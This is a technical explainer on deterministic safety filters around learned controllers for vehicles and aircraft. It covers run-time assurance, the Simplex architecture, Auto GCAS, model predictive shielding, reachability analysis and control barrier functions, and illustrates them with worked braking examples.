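# Deterministic safety filters around learned controllers for autonomous vehicles and aircraft

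## What a safety filter is

A safety filter is a layer of software between a controller and the machine it controls. Many times a second, it checks the controller's latest command, and if that command could lead to a crash, it sends a different one to the brakes, steering or control surfaces. Several fields developed the idea at the same time. Aerospace engineers call it run-time assurance, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, use a variety called a shield. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) brought these methods into one framework, and most of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

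The controller whose commands the filter checks is called the *task policy*. It pursues the mission, such as following a route or holding a lane. The task policy can be a human pilot, as with Auto GCAS, a filter that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives towards the ground. In current research, it is usually a trained neural network.

### Why engineers wrap a learned controller

To get conventional flight software approved under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators both accept, engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test until they have exercised the code and checked its behaviour against the requirements. The same process suits software for a car's brakes, because someone wrote each line for a reason they can explain.

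*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists the places where a neural network breaks this chain. Nobody writes down the network's behaviour, because it emerges from training data. Training produces a large collection of numbers, called weights, and no one can identify which weights implement a given requirement. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run, also stops working as a measure of how thorough the testing has been. In conventional code, if a braking routine has a separate branch for wet roads, coverage stays below 100% until someone tests a wet road. Every input to a network exercises all its neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage while providing engineers with almost no information.

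Properties of the network itself can be proved mathematically, but only if the network is small. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reluplex, an early verification tool, proved ten properties of small networks built for aircraft collision avoidance, but that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Testing alone is also impractical. The target in commercial aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

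According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not initially accept machine learning at the two highest assurance levels, and the first joint American and European standard for airborne machine learning also excludes them. These levels cover the software whose failure would do the most harm.

So engineers leave the network unverified and verify a smaller filter around it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) argues for this approach. A filter contains no mission logic, so it is usually simpler to verify than the controller it guards. Verifying it does not get harder as the controller grows, and engineers need not repeat the work when they retrain the controller, which may happen every few weeks with neural networks. The paper also warns that a filter is meant to raise confidence in a controller that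 is already somewhat trustworthy, and does not justify deploying an untrustworthy one.

### One control cycle

Engineers need a model of the machine to say what a filter does. The *state*, x, is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next. The *command*, u, is whatever the controller can set at each cycle. The *disturbance*, d, is everything the controller does not set, including wind, worn parts, errors in the model and the actions of others. The model gives the next state as a function of these three, x′ = f(x, u, d).

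For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight road, 40 m from a stationary obstacle, and can brake at 6 m/s². Its state is its distance from the obstacle and its speed, and its command is an acceleration. We assume for now that there is no disturbance and that the brakes act instantly. The filter runs ten times a second and has a *fallback policy*, a safety-oriented rule it can always use, which here is full braking.

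The task policy proposes holding 20 m/s, perhaps because nothing in its training resembled this obstacle. The *monitor*, the part of the filter that does the checking, computes where the car would be one cycle later and whether full braking could still stop it in time. The car would be 38 m from the obstacle. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a, here 400/12 = 33.3 m, so the monitor passes the command unchanged. It does the same on the next two cycles, at 36 m and 34 m. On the fourth cycle, the same proposal would put the car 32 m away, too close to stop. The monitor rejects it, the filter applies full braking instead, and the car stops about 70 cm from the obstacle.

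The *intervention* is what the filter does when it rejects a command. The crudest intervention is to replace the command with the fallback, as above. A filter can also correct the command by the smallest amount that satisfies the monitor. On that fourth cycle, braking at about 4 m/s² would be enough, followed by full braking from the next cycle on. A third option is to blend the two commands, giving the fallback more weight as the danger gets closer. In each case, the filter only lets through commands after which the fallback would still work, and the proof that filters work depends on this.

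### Why "not yet crashed" is different from "safe"

The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter. For the car, these are the states in which it has hit the obstacle. All other states form the *constraint set*, but not all of them are safe.

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, has not yet collided with anything, but it needs 33.3 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, it will hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues, who use the same kind of example with a car approaching a wall, call such states inevitable collision states. A monitor that checked only whether a collision had occurred would not flag any of them.

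The useful set is smaller. A *safe set* is a set of states outside the failure set within which some control rule can keep the system forever. For the car, a formula describes it. Let p be the distance to the obstacle and define

h(p, v) = p − v²/12,

the distance left over after a full stop. The safe set is where h is zero or more. At 40 m and 20 m/s, h is 6.7 m; at 30 m it is −3.3 m. Under full braking h does not change at all, because the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, and this is why the car can stay in the set once it is there. At a steady 20 m/s, h falls by 20 m every second, so the car that starts 40 m away has a third of a second before it leaves the safe set. It would take two full seconds to reach the obstacle.

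Small safe sets are easy to find, but large ones are harder. The set of all parked positions is safe because a parked car can stay parked, but a filter built on it would never let the car move. Roboticists know a related problem as the freezing robot problem. The largest safe set, called the maximal safe set, contains every state from which some control rule could avoid failure. For a car that can only brake, the formula above gives exactly that set. If the car can also swerve, the maximal set is larger, because steering can prevent failure from some states where braking can't. No one-line formula describes this larger set.

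### Deterministic, analytic and guaranteed

Writers often praise safety filters as "deterministic", meaning that they can be trusted. The word can refer to at least three separate properties. A filter is *deterministic* if the same input always gives the same output, *analytic* if its designers computed it from an explicit model of the machine and its surroundings, and *guaranteed* if a theorem with stated assumptions covers what it does.

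A trained network with fixed weights is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and it ordinarily returns the same output for the same input. Some AI systems don't, such as chatbots that sample their words. The confusion between learned and non-deterministic systems also appears in the standards world. EUROCAE's *WG 114*, the page of the European group drafting the machine-learning standard, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier report's more careful point that the link between requirements and implementation is statistical in a learned system, but then treats this as if the same input might give different outputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues correctly describe the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. The problem, they write, is that the logic behind the outputs comes from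 correlations in data, with no human-written requirement behind it.

The braking rule of the running example, which brakes before h turns negative, has all three properties. It is a formula, it comes from the physics of braking, and the car provably stops in time provided that the obstacle stays put, the brakes deliver 6 m/s² and the measurements are right. A rule can easily have the first two properties but lack the third. For example, a rule that brakes fully when the time to collision, distance divided by speed, drops to 1.5 seconds is deterministic and comes from an explicit model of motion at constant speed. At 10 m/s, the car starts braking 15 m from the obstacle and needs 8.3 m to stop. At 20 m/s, it starts braking 30 m away but needs 33.3 m. The rule works up to 18 m/s and always brakes too late to prevent a crash above that speed.

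ACAS X, the planned successor to the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, uses a lookup table. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each state leads to the next with specified probabilities, and compute a score for every possible advisory in every state. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score. This method is deterministic, and it is also analytic because every entry is computed from an explicit model. It doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid collision, because the optimisation maximises an average over random traffic, and the best average can include encounters that end in collision.

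The same table illustrates why a claim of "guaranteed" behavior must specify what is guaranteed. The raw version takes hundreds of gigabytes and a current flight computer has about 512 megabytes, so researchers compress the table into a neural network, which gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues, working with simplified open-source versions, add a second, small table that lists every state where the network errs and overrides it there. In their best designs, the network reproduces at least 97% of the entries and the small table corrects the rest. By checking every grid point, they can prove that the combination matches the original table at all of them. This guarantee does not cover states between grid points, and the combination reproduces any faults in the original table.

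A neural network can also serve as the monitor. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, trained a network to estimate how safe each state of a simulated robot car was, along with a fallback policy. This monitor allowed fewer violations than two standard training methods, but it did not prevent them all. They then kept the learned fallback and replaced the monitor with a simulation. On each cycle, the simulation ran the proposed command followed by the fallback, and the filter approved the command only if the simulated car came safely to rest. This filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Both monitors can be deterministic, but no theorem covers the network's estimate. The simulation checks a condition that is sufficient for safety as long as the simulator is right, so a filter can have a guarantee even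 if its fallback is a neural network.

### What a guarantee promises, and where

A *robust guarantee* is a proof that no failure occurs for any disturbance within stated bounds. If the car's brakes may deliver anything from 5 to 6 m/s², a robust filter has to plan for 5. The car then needs 40 m to stop, so the car in the example starts on the edge of its safe set and the filter must brake immediately. A *probabilistic guarantee* is weaker, proving only that failure has at most a stated probability under a stated distribution. If engineers know that braking falls below 5.5 m/s² in only one emergency stop in 10,000, a filter that plans for 5.5 can wait until 36.4 m remain, with at most that one-in-10,000 risk of failure.

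The extra 3.6 m of freedom comes with a weaker guarantee. Hsu and colleagues point out that under a probabilistic guarantee, catastrophe can happen even when every assumption holds. They think this is tolerable for a robot vacuum cleaner but much less so for a car, where the dangerous events are mostly rare ones that a statistical assessment can miss. The period the probability refers to also matters. Some methods bound the chance of failure per control cycle. A filter that runs ten times a second goes through 36,000 cycles an hour, so a bound of one in a million per cycle guarantees only that the chance of failure in an hour is at most 3.6%.

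Either way, the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, called the *operational design domain*, which are the circumstances in which a system is designed to work. They may restrict the weather, the type of road, the time of day or the behaviour of other traffic. In the running example, they would include a dry, level road and a stationary obstacle. A safety proof shows only that a specified class of failure will not happen under specified conditions, so Hsu and colleagues are right to call it a misreading when critics sometimes object that such proofs chase an impossible "absolute safety". A better objection is that the conditions may not hold on a real road. Hobbs and colleagues point out that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the real system deviates significantly from it.

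### The separation of safety from performance

The most attractive claim made for safety filters is that they split one difficult design problem into two easier ones. A designer would otherwise have to find a policy that performs as well as possible and never fails. An ideal filter prevents the failures, so the designer can optimize the policy for performance alone.

A safety filter is perfect if it passes every command that keeps the next state inside the maximal safe set, whatever the disturbance, and changes every other command. Hsu and colleagues state as a proposition that, from a safe starting state, the best performance of any policy running behind a perfect filter equals the best performance of any safe policy. The filtered system is safe whatever the policy proposes, so it cannot outperform the best safe policy. It can match that policy because the filter passes all of the policy's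 commands unchanged.

The designer can ignore safety when choosing the task policy but not the filter, because the proposition describes the policy that is best *with the filter in place*. A policy tuned without the filter may do poorly once the filter starts to override it. The result also requires the filter to intervene whenever safety requires it, and only then. Suppose a cautious engineer designs the car's filter for 4 m/s² of braking. The filter then uses a stopping distance of 50 m and begins to brake nearly 17 m earlier than the car requires. The car stays safe, but the filter rules out any policy that would have driven on for those 17 m, and no change to the task policy can restore that option.

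Perfect filters are rare because they require the maximal safe set. Computing it means determining, for every state, whether the best possible control could keep the system safe under the worst possible disturbance. The general method lays a grid over the states and works backwards from failure. With 100 grid points per variable, the two-variable car needs 10,000 points, and a six-variable system needs a trillion. Two cars that can steer, each with a position in the plane, a heading and a speed, have eight variables between them and need ten thousand trillion points. Hsu and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables. The simulated robot car of Oh and colleagues has more than 40 observation variables, even though its task is much simpler than driving in real traffic.

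Designers therefore either use a smaller set that they can prove safe, which loses some performance, or have a neural network approximate the maximal safe set, which loses the proof. *FAITH* (2026), which presents a method for systems with many variables, takes the second approach. It includes its own version of the separation result for a perfect filter, with a remark that the learned filter only approximates one, so the result "is not a guarantee for the deployed controller".

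## Switching to a checked backup manoeuvre

The easiest way to get a usable safe set is to choose a well-understood fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking or a climb, and work out from which states it still succeeds. Those states form a safe set because the fallback is a control rule that keeps the system inside it. The filter must then stop the task policy from leaving that set.

### The Simplex architecture

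Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an influential early version of this approach in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade a running machine's control software without having to trust the new code. Their Simplex architecture runs a complex controller that performs well but is unverified alongside a simple, verified one. A small decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller when the state reaches a boundary that engineers verified beforehand. The design does not depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network.

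To find the boundary, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like energy in a system with friction, never rises while the simple controller is running. If every state below some level of this function lies outside the failure set, those states form a safe set, because the simple controller keeps the system below that level.

The handover has to happen slightly before the boundary, because the machine keeps moving between checks. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². A decision module that uses only the state must allow for the network commanding full acceleration over the next tenth of a second, so it has to take over about 36.4 m from the obstacle. A monitor that also checks the proposed command can wait until 35.3 m if that command is to hold speed.

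An explicit boundary is computed in advance, which isn't possible for many machines. For example, whether a fighter jet can still pull out of a dive depends on its speed, attitude and weight, and on the terrain below. The alternative is an implicit boundary, where the filter simulates the fallback from the current state to check whether it works. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) divides filters into four types, based on whether the boundary is explicit or implicit and whether the filter intervenes by switching or by optimisation.

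### Auto GCAS

The best-known filter with an implicit boundary is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is meant to keep pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses but 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

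The system carries a digital map of terrain heights. It uses the aircraft's position and performance data to continually predict the path of a recovery started immediately, and compares this path with the map. When further delay would leave too little room to recover, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. The system is software, so the Air Force could add it to F-16s that already had digital flight computers.

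*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's own magazine, lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority. The first, "do no harm", means the system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the airframe or pilot, or endanger either. The second is "do not interfere", so that pilots can still fly low, fire at ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

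Preventing collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last because a pilot can switch off a system that keeps taking over the controls during low-level flight, and it then prevents no collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* describes a monitor that orders a recovery only when a collision is highly likely, so that the pilot will not find it a nuisance.

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots. In Hobbs and colleagues' reconstruction, the turn decayed into a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and later "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed "two recover" three times. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shapiro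 writes that the student had less than four seconds to live. Lockheed Martin adds that he regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had flown the recovery until they watched the recording from the head-up display.

In the latest count, from 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin Israel said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from AFRL, the laboratory that developed the system, lists 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. These counts come from the system's maker and developer, but they are based on individual incidents, often with cockpit video. Both exceed the ten lives that the Air Force expected in 2016 to save over the remaining service life of its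 F-16s. The US Navy will now fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### From pilots to learned controllers

The mechanism also works unchanged with a neural network. Auto GCAS would respond to a dive in the same way whether the cause was a network misinterpreting its inputs or a student pilot losing consciousness. Hobbs and colleagues describe this approach as agnostic to the structure of the primary controller.

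The safety record carries over less well to learned controllers. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. That is excellent for pilots, most of whom will never need it. But if a badly trained network needed rescuing once an hour and the filter failed in 2% of cases, the aircraft would last about 50 hours on average. The flight tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, but even if those were a fair sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. A pilot is also a second safeguard, because pilots usually notice the ground before the system has to act, and they may wake up and help, as the student did.

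The ranking of the requirements should also change. "Do no harm" still belongs at the top, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause the crash it was meant to prevent. "Do not interfere" matters less because a network, unlike a pilot, won't switch off a filter that interferes too often. Interference still reduces performance, but a designer can accept that and make the filter step in whenever it can't rule out a crash. A proof of safety needs this rule, which is more cautious than the one in Auto GCAS, where the system steps in only when a crash is nearly certain.

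The engineers who tested an early version of the system on an experimental F-16 let the pilot override it at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, records that they changed their minds after testing showed that even a slight override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum altitude. The fielded system does have an override, but there is no case for giving one to an unverified network, because the filter can't guarantee anything if the network can overrule it.

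### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding turns the same idea into a provably correct procedure. It needs a model of the machine, a fallback policy, and a *terminal set*, which is a small set of safe states that the machine never leaves under the fallback policy once it gets there. For a car, the terminal set can be all the positions in which it is parked clear of obstacles. We assume for now that the model is exact.

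On every control cycle, the filter does the following:

1. It takes the command that the task policy proposes and simulates one cycle with it.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback for a fixed number of further cycles, the horizon.
3. It accepts the command if no simulated state is in the failure set and the last one is in the terminal set.
4. Otherwise it discards the command and applies the fallback from the present state.

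In the running example, the braking filter rejects the network's proposal on the fourth cycle, when the car is 34 m from the obstacle. The check on the third cycle already showed that braking from 34 m would avoid the obstacle, so the filter can brake without searching for a safe manoeuvre.

The terminal set allows a simulation of a few seconds to establish safety for all later time. Without it, a filter that simulated one second of braking and checked only for collisions would accept a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, because the car would still be 13 m away after that second. But the car would then be moving at 14 m/s and need 16.3 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle.

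The horizon also has to be long enough for the fallback to reach the terminal set. Braking from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds. With a two-second horizon, the simulated car would still be moving at 8 m/s at the end. The filter would then reject the proposal even on an empty road, in effect limiting the car to 12 m/s.

Simulating in steps can miss a collision too. At 20 m/s the car moves 2 m per cycle, so the simulated car can be in front of a thin barrier on one step and behind it on the next. Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter built on a step-by-step model must also ensure safety between the steps. Here the filter could check all the road the car sweeps over.

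### The general theorem

Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem that covers this filter and most others. Let S be the set of states from which using the fallback from then on never leads to failure, whatever the disturbance. For the braking car, S is the set where h is zero or more. The theorem puts one condition on the monitor and another on the intervention.

- *The monitor.* If it passes a command u in state x, then x is not a failure state, and the next state f(x, u, d) lies in S for every disturbance d within the bounds.
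- *The intervention.* Whenever the monitor would pass the fallback's own command, the filter must send out a command that the monitor passes.

The theorem is that if the monitor passes the fallback's command in the starting state, the filtered system never fails, for any task policy and any disturbance within the bounds.

For a filter that switches, the proof shows by induction that the system is always in S. The initial state is in S. Suppose the present state is in S too. If the monitor passes the proposed command, the next state is in S, because the monitor passes only commands that lead to S. If the monitor rejects the command, the filter applies the fallback. Since the present state is in S, the fallback keeps the path from it free of failure for ever. The next state lies on that path, so it is also in S. The system therefore stays in S on every cycle and never reaches a failure state,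 because S contains none.

This argument does not depend on the task policy, so the guarantee holds for a pilot, a well-trained network or a random number generator. The filter only has to keep the fallback available, even if it never runs.

The proof requires the monitor to reject every command that leads out of S, but it still holds if the monitor also rejects some safe commands. A monitor that waits until a crash is highly likely, as Auto GCAS does to avoid nuisance activations, does not meet this requirement.

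After an accepted command the new state is in S, but an overly conservative monitor might reject even the fallback. The second condition then requires nothing of the filter. A switching filter is still safe, because it applies the fallback whenever a check fails. A filter that corrects commands instead of switching needs an explicit rule for this case, usually to continue with the last plan that passed.

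The theorem does not apply to a system that starts outside S, such as a car at 20 m/s whose sensors first detect the obstacle 30 m away.

### When the model is only roughly right

Real brakes do not deliver exactly 6 m/s². If engineers can bound the error, the filter can simulate every possible outcome at once. The *forward-reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system could be in at that time, given its starting state, its control policy and any disturbance within the bounds. The filter computes all the states that could follow the present one under the proposed command, then all those that could follow from these under the fallback, and so on to the horizon. It accepts the command if none of the sets touches the failure set and the last one lies entirely inside the terminal set.

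Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from an obstacle, and its brakes deliver between 5 and 6 m/s². The proposed action is to hold speed for one cycle, which would bring the car to 48 m from the obstacle. If it then braked, it would cover 17 to 17.5 m after one second, 28 to 30 m after two and 33 to 37.5 m after three, and it would stop after 33.3 to 40 m. The uncertainty grows to nearly 7 m, but even in the worst case the car stops 8 m short of the obstacle, so the filter accepts the proposal. It will keep accepting proposals until one would put the car less than 40 m from the obstacle.

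The induction works as before, but it now depends on the check covering every disturbance. The sets are hard to compute. For a car on a straight road, two extreme cases are enough, but a car that steers on a slippery surface can end up in an awkwardly shaped region of positions, headings and speeds. Engineers enclose such regions in simpler, slightly larger shapes. The guarantee still holds because the true state is inside the larger shape, but the filter rejects some safe commands. The excess accumulates over a long horizon.

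Reachability-based trajectory design, one of the methods that Hsu and colleagues review, can do much of its computation before the car drives off. It starts from a family of planned manoeuvres and calculates how far the vehicle could stray from each one. While the car is driving, the filter rules out every manoeuvre whose set of possible positions does not end in a stop clear of obstacles, and the planner picks from the rest. Another method, by Bastani and Li, simulates a random sample of disturbances instead of all of them, which takes less computation but makes the guarantee probabilistic. Sets of possible positions can also describe where other road users might go, if the designer assumes limits on how they drive.

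### Predictive safety filters

A fixed fallback can be a poor choice in a particular situation. Full braking is no use to the car at 30 m, but steering round the obstacle might be. A *predictive safety filter* works out a new backup plan on each cycle by solving an optimisation problem. It looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, … up to the horizon that

- makes the first command as close as possible to the proposal, by minimising ‖u₀ − u_task‖²,
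- keeps every predicted state out of the failure set, and
- ends in the terminal set.

The filter sends u₀ to the machine and keeps the rest of the sequence as its backup. u₀ equals the proposal if the proposal is harmless, and otherwise differs from it by as little as the constraints allow. The filter therefore checks and intervenes in a single step.

The safety argument is again by induction. If the filter found a plan on the last cycle, the machine has since carried out the first command, and the remaining ones still lead to the terminal set. Adding one more command that keeps the machine in that set gives a valid plan for the present cycle. So a plan always exists if one existed at the start, a property called *recursive feasibility*. If the optimiser runs out of time or fails to find a solution, the filter can follow the old plan. To cope with disturbances, designers plan with a slightly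 enlarged failure set, a smaller terminal set and a narrower range of commands. These margins leave room for a tracking controller to hold the machine near the plan. This version of the method is called tube MPC, after the tube of possible states around the planned path.

This design assumes that the task policy proposes one manoeuvre at a time. Many learned policies produce several, each with a probability, for example passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A filter that follows only the most likely one can leave the vehicle stuck. If the most likely option is to pass on the left and the left is blocked, the filter will find the closest safe approximation to going left, which may be to stop.

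*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, November 2026) describes a version that considers all the manoeuvres together. The filter treats the policy's output as a probability distribution over whole trajectories, with a peak at each manoeuvre, and searches for the most probable trajectory that satisfies the constraints. When an obstacle rules out the highest peak, the solution can move to another without a switching rule. The filter solves one optimisation problem per cycle, however many manoeuvres there are.

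The method was tested on simulated parking with four possible bays and a separately trained policy for each. In 50 scenarios a wall blocked the bays that the policy at first preferred, and in another 50 those bays were open. The baselines were a filter that follows the most likely manoeuvre and one that filters all four manoeuvres separately and picks the best result.

| Filter | Parked, 1 s horizon | Parked, 2 s horizon |
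|---|---|---|
| Likeliest manoeuvre only | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Four filtered separately | 0 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| All considered together | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

None of the filters allowed a collision. The two older ones failed by stopping short. With the longer horizon and open bays, the simplest filter parked all 50 times and the new one 49, so the new filter's advantage at that horizon came entirely from the blocked scenarios. The filter must also be fast, because the simulated car takes a new command every 100 milliseconds. At the longer horizon, the new filter needed about 80 milliseconds per cycle on a desktop computer, while filtering the four manoeuvres separately took between 237 and 351 milliseconds.

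The collision record is weak evidence that the filter would protect a faster car. Jun and Joa acknowledge that their filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility, and it has no terminal set or backup policy yet. In their model, the car never exceeds 3 m/s and reaches any commanded speed within one cycle, so it can stop almost on the spot and hardly needs a terminal set. A car at 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds to stop, so a two-second plan that avoids every obstacle could still end in a state from which a crash is certain, as in the one-second simulation above.

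### What a poor fallback costs

In all these designs, the filter accepts a command only if the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. A weaker fallback can handle fewer situations, so the filter has to intervene earlier and more often. Suppose a designer chooses a fallback that brakes at only 2 m/s² to keep passengers comfortable. The car then needs 100 m to stop from 20 m/s. At 40 m from an obstacle, the filter would limit it to 12.6 m/s, whereas full braking would have allowed 21.9 m/s. The gentle fallback makes the ride worse, because the filter brakes for obstacles that a driver would not yet have reacted to.

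Giving the filter several fallbacks helps because it can accept a command if any one of them would work. If the tyres can supply 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a car at 20 m/s can move 2 m to the side and straighten up within about 25 m, which is 8 m less than it needs to stop. When the next lane is free, a filter with both manoeuvres available can therefore wait longer before overriding the task policy. Aircraft designers also use several fallbacks. An F-16 climbs so well that a single pull-up is enough, but many aircraft turn better than they climb. openGCAS, the version in the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, therefore computes three escapes at all times: a straight pull-up and a climbing turn to each side.

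The terminal set also affects how often the filter intervenes. If only a parked car counts as safe, the filter must be able to stop the car within the horizon from every state it allows. A larger terminal set, such as one that includes following another car at a proven safe distance, is easier to reach, so the filter intervenes less. Aeroplanes can't stop in flight, so their designers must find a motion that can continue safely, such as circling above the highest ground nearby.

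A learned fallback, such as the one Oh and colleagues used in a simulated robot car, can escape from more situations than a simple rule can. Hsu and colleagues describe training a fallback against a second network, which is trained to find the most damaging disturbances. On each cycle, a monitor computes the forward-reachable set under the trained fallback. If the training went badly, more commands fail the monitor's check and the car is slower, but the guarantee is the same.

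## Computing the set of safe states: reachability and barrier functions

Each filter in the previous section starts from a fallback that a designer chose, which limits how large its safe set can be. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the largest safe set, and the same calculation produces the best possible fallback. Control barrier functions usually give a smaller set, but they correct commands more smoothly. Both methods need a function that scores every state for safety. This function is so hard to find for machines with many state variables that researchers now train neural networks to approximate it.

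### Safety as a game

Suppose two players control the car. One chooses the commands and tries to keep the car out of the failure set, while the other chooses the disturbance, within its bounds, and tries to force the car into it. A state is safe if the first player, starting from that state, can keep the car out of the failure set whatever the second player does.

Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, showed how to solve a win-or-lose game like this by giving each outcome a numerical score. In a game where a pursuer tries to catch an evader, the score is the smallest distance between them. The pursuer tries to minimize it and the evader tries to maximize it, and the best strategies for this scored game are also the best strategies for the original one.

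For a safety filter, the score comes from a *margin function* g(x), which is negative inside the failure set and zero or positive outside it. For the car, g is the distance to the obstacle. The *reachability value function* V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both players play optimally from state x. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here f(x, u, d) is the next state, u ranges over the commands the machine can carry out, and d ranges over the disturbances within the bounds. The equation holds because the worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin from the next state on. The minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, so the second player picks the disturbance after seeing the command. This assumption is cautious because real wind does not react to commands.

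V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it iteratively. It starts with V = g, the value if the game ended immediately, and each evaluation of the right-hand side extends the game by one time step. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, with one-second steps and no disturbance, the best command is full braking throughout. The value is then 30 m with no time left, 13 m with one second left, 2 m with two, −3 m with three, and −3.3 m with four or more. If the car starts 40 m away, the value settles at 6.7 m.

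For every state of this car, the value settles at p − v²/12, the function h from the braking example. The reachability computation produces this formula without being given a stopping distance. If the brakes can deliver anything from 5 to 6 m/s², the second player always picks 5, and the value becomes p − v²/10.

### The least restrictive filter

The maximal safe set contains exactly the states where V is zero or more. The best fallback, written π*(x), is the command that makes the worst-case value of the next state as large as possible. Together they give a filter:

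- If V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance d, pass the task policy's command u.
- Otherwise, apply π*(x).

This filter is safe from any state x with V(x) ≥ 0. V(x) is the smaller of two quantities, one of which is the best worst-case value of the next state, so that value is also at least zero. The fallback therefore keeps the next state in the set whatever the disturbance does, and so does any command that passes the test. No safe filter could allow more commands, because if a command fails the test, some disturbance leads to a state with a negative value, from which the second player can force a failure. This is the perfect filter described earlier, which Hsu and colleagues call least restrictive.

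Computing V on the kind of grid described in the first section takes a lot of memory and computation. At four bytes each, the trillion values for a six-variable system fill 4 terabytes, and a seventh variable would raise that to 400. On every pass, the computer must also test commands against disturbances at every point. Engineers extend the method to larger systems by splitting a system into smaller parts, starting from a good first guess or building special hardware, but the memory and computation required still grow exponentially with the number of variables. A rigid aircraft has twelve variables if the model includes position, velocity, attitude and rates of rotation.

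### Chatter

Even with an exact V, a switching filter can give a rough ride. Suppose the filter is designed for brakes that deliver only 5 m/s², but today they deliver the full 6, and the network keeps commanding constant speed. At 20 m/s and a distance of 40 m, the car is on the edge of the safe set, so the filter brakes. The car slows faster than the filter's design assumes, so the margin grows. After five cycles, the margin is large enough for the filter to allow one cycle at constant speed, which uses up almost all of it. The filter then brakes for another five cycles, and the passengers feel the brakes release and re-engage every 0.6 seconds.

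Control engineers call this *chatter*. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it wears actuators, interrupts other onboard equipment and makes passengers unhappy. One remedy is hysteresis, where the filter keeps braking until the margin is well above the level at which it started braking. Another is to blend the two commands near the boundary. Auto GCAS avoids chatter by keeping control until the aircraft is on a safe path, while control barrier functions avoid it by increasing the correction gradually as the margin shrinks.

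### The barrier condition

Wieland and colleagues introduced control barrier functions, and Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada gave them their present form in 2014, using adaptive cruise control as the example. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory in full.

Start with a function h that is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. The filter must stop h from becoming negative. Some earlier methods did this by never letting h fall at all. For the car that would mean full braking even 500 m from the obstacle, because anything less reduces h. An older theorem by Nagumo shows that h only has to stop falling at the very edge of the set, but a rule that acts only there switches on and off abruptly. The barrier condition lies between these two:

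dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it, and at h = 0 it reaches zero. If the condition always holds, h can't fall faster than exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). A quantity that starts positive and obeys this bound stays positive.

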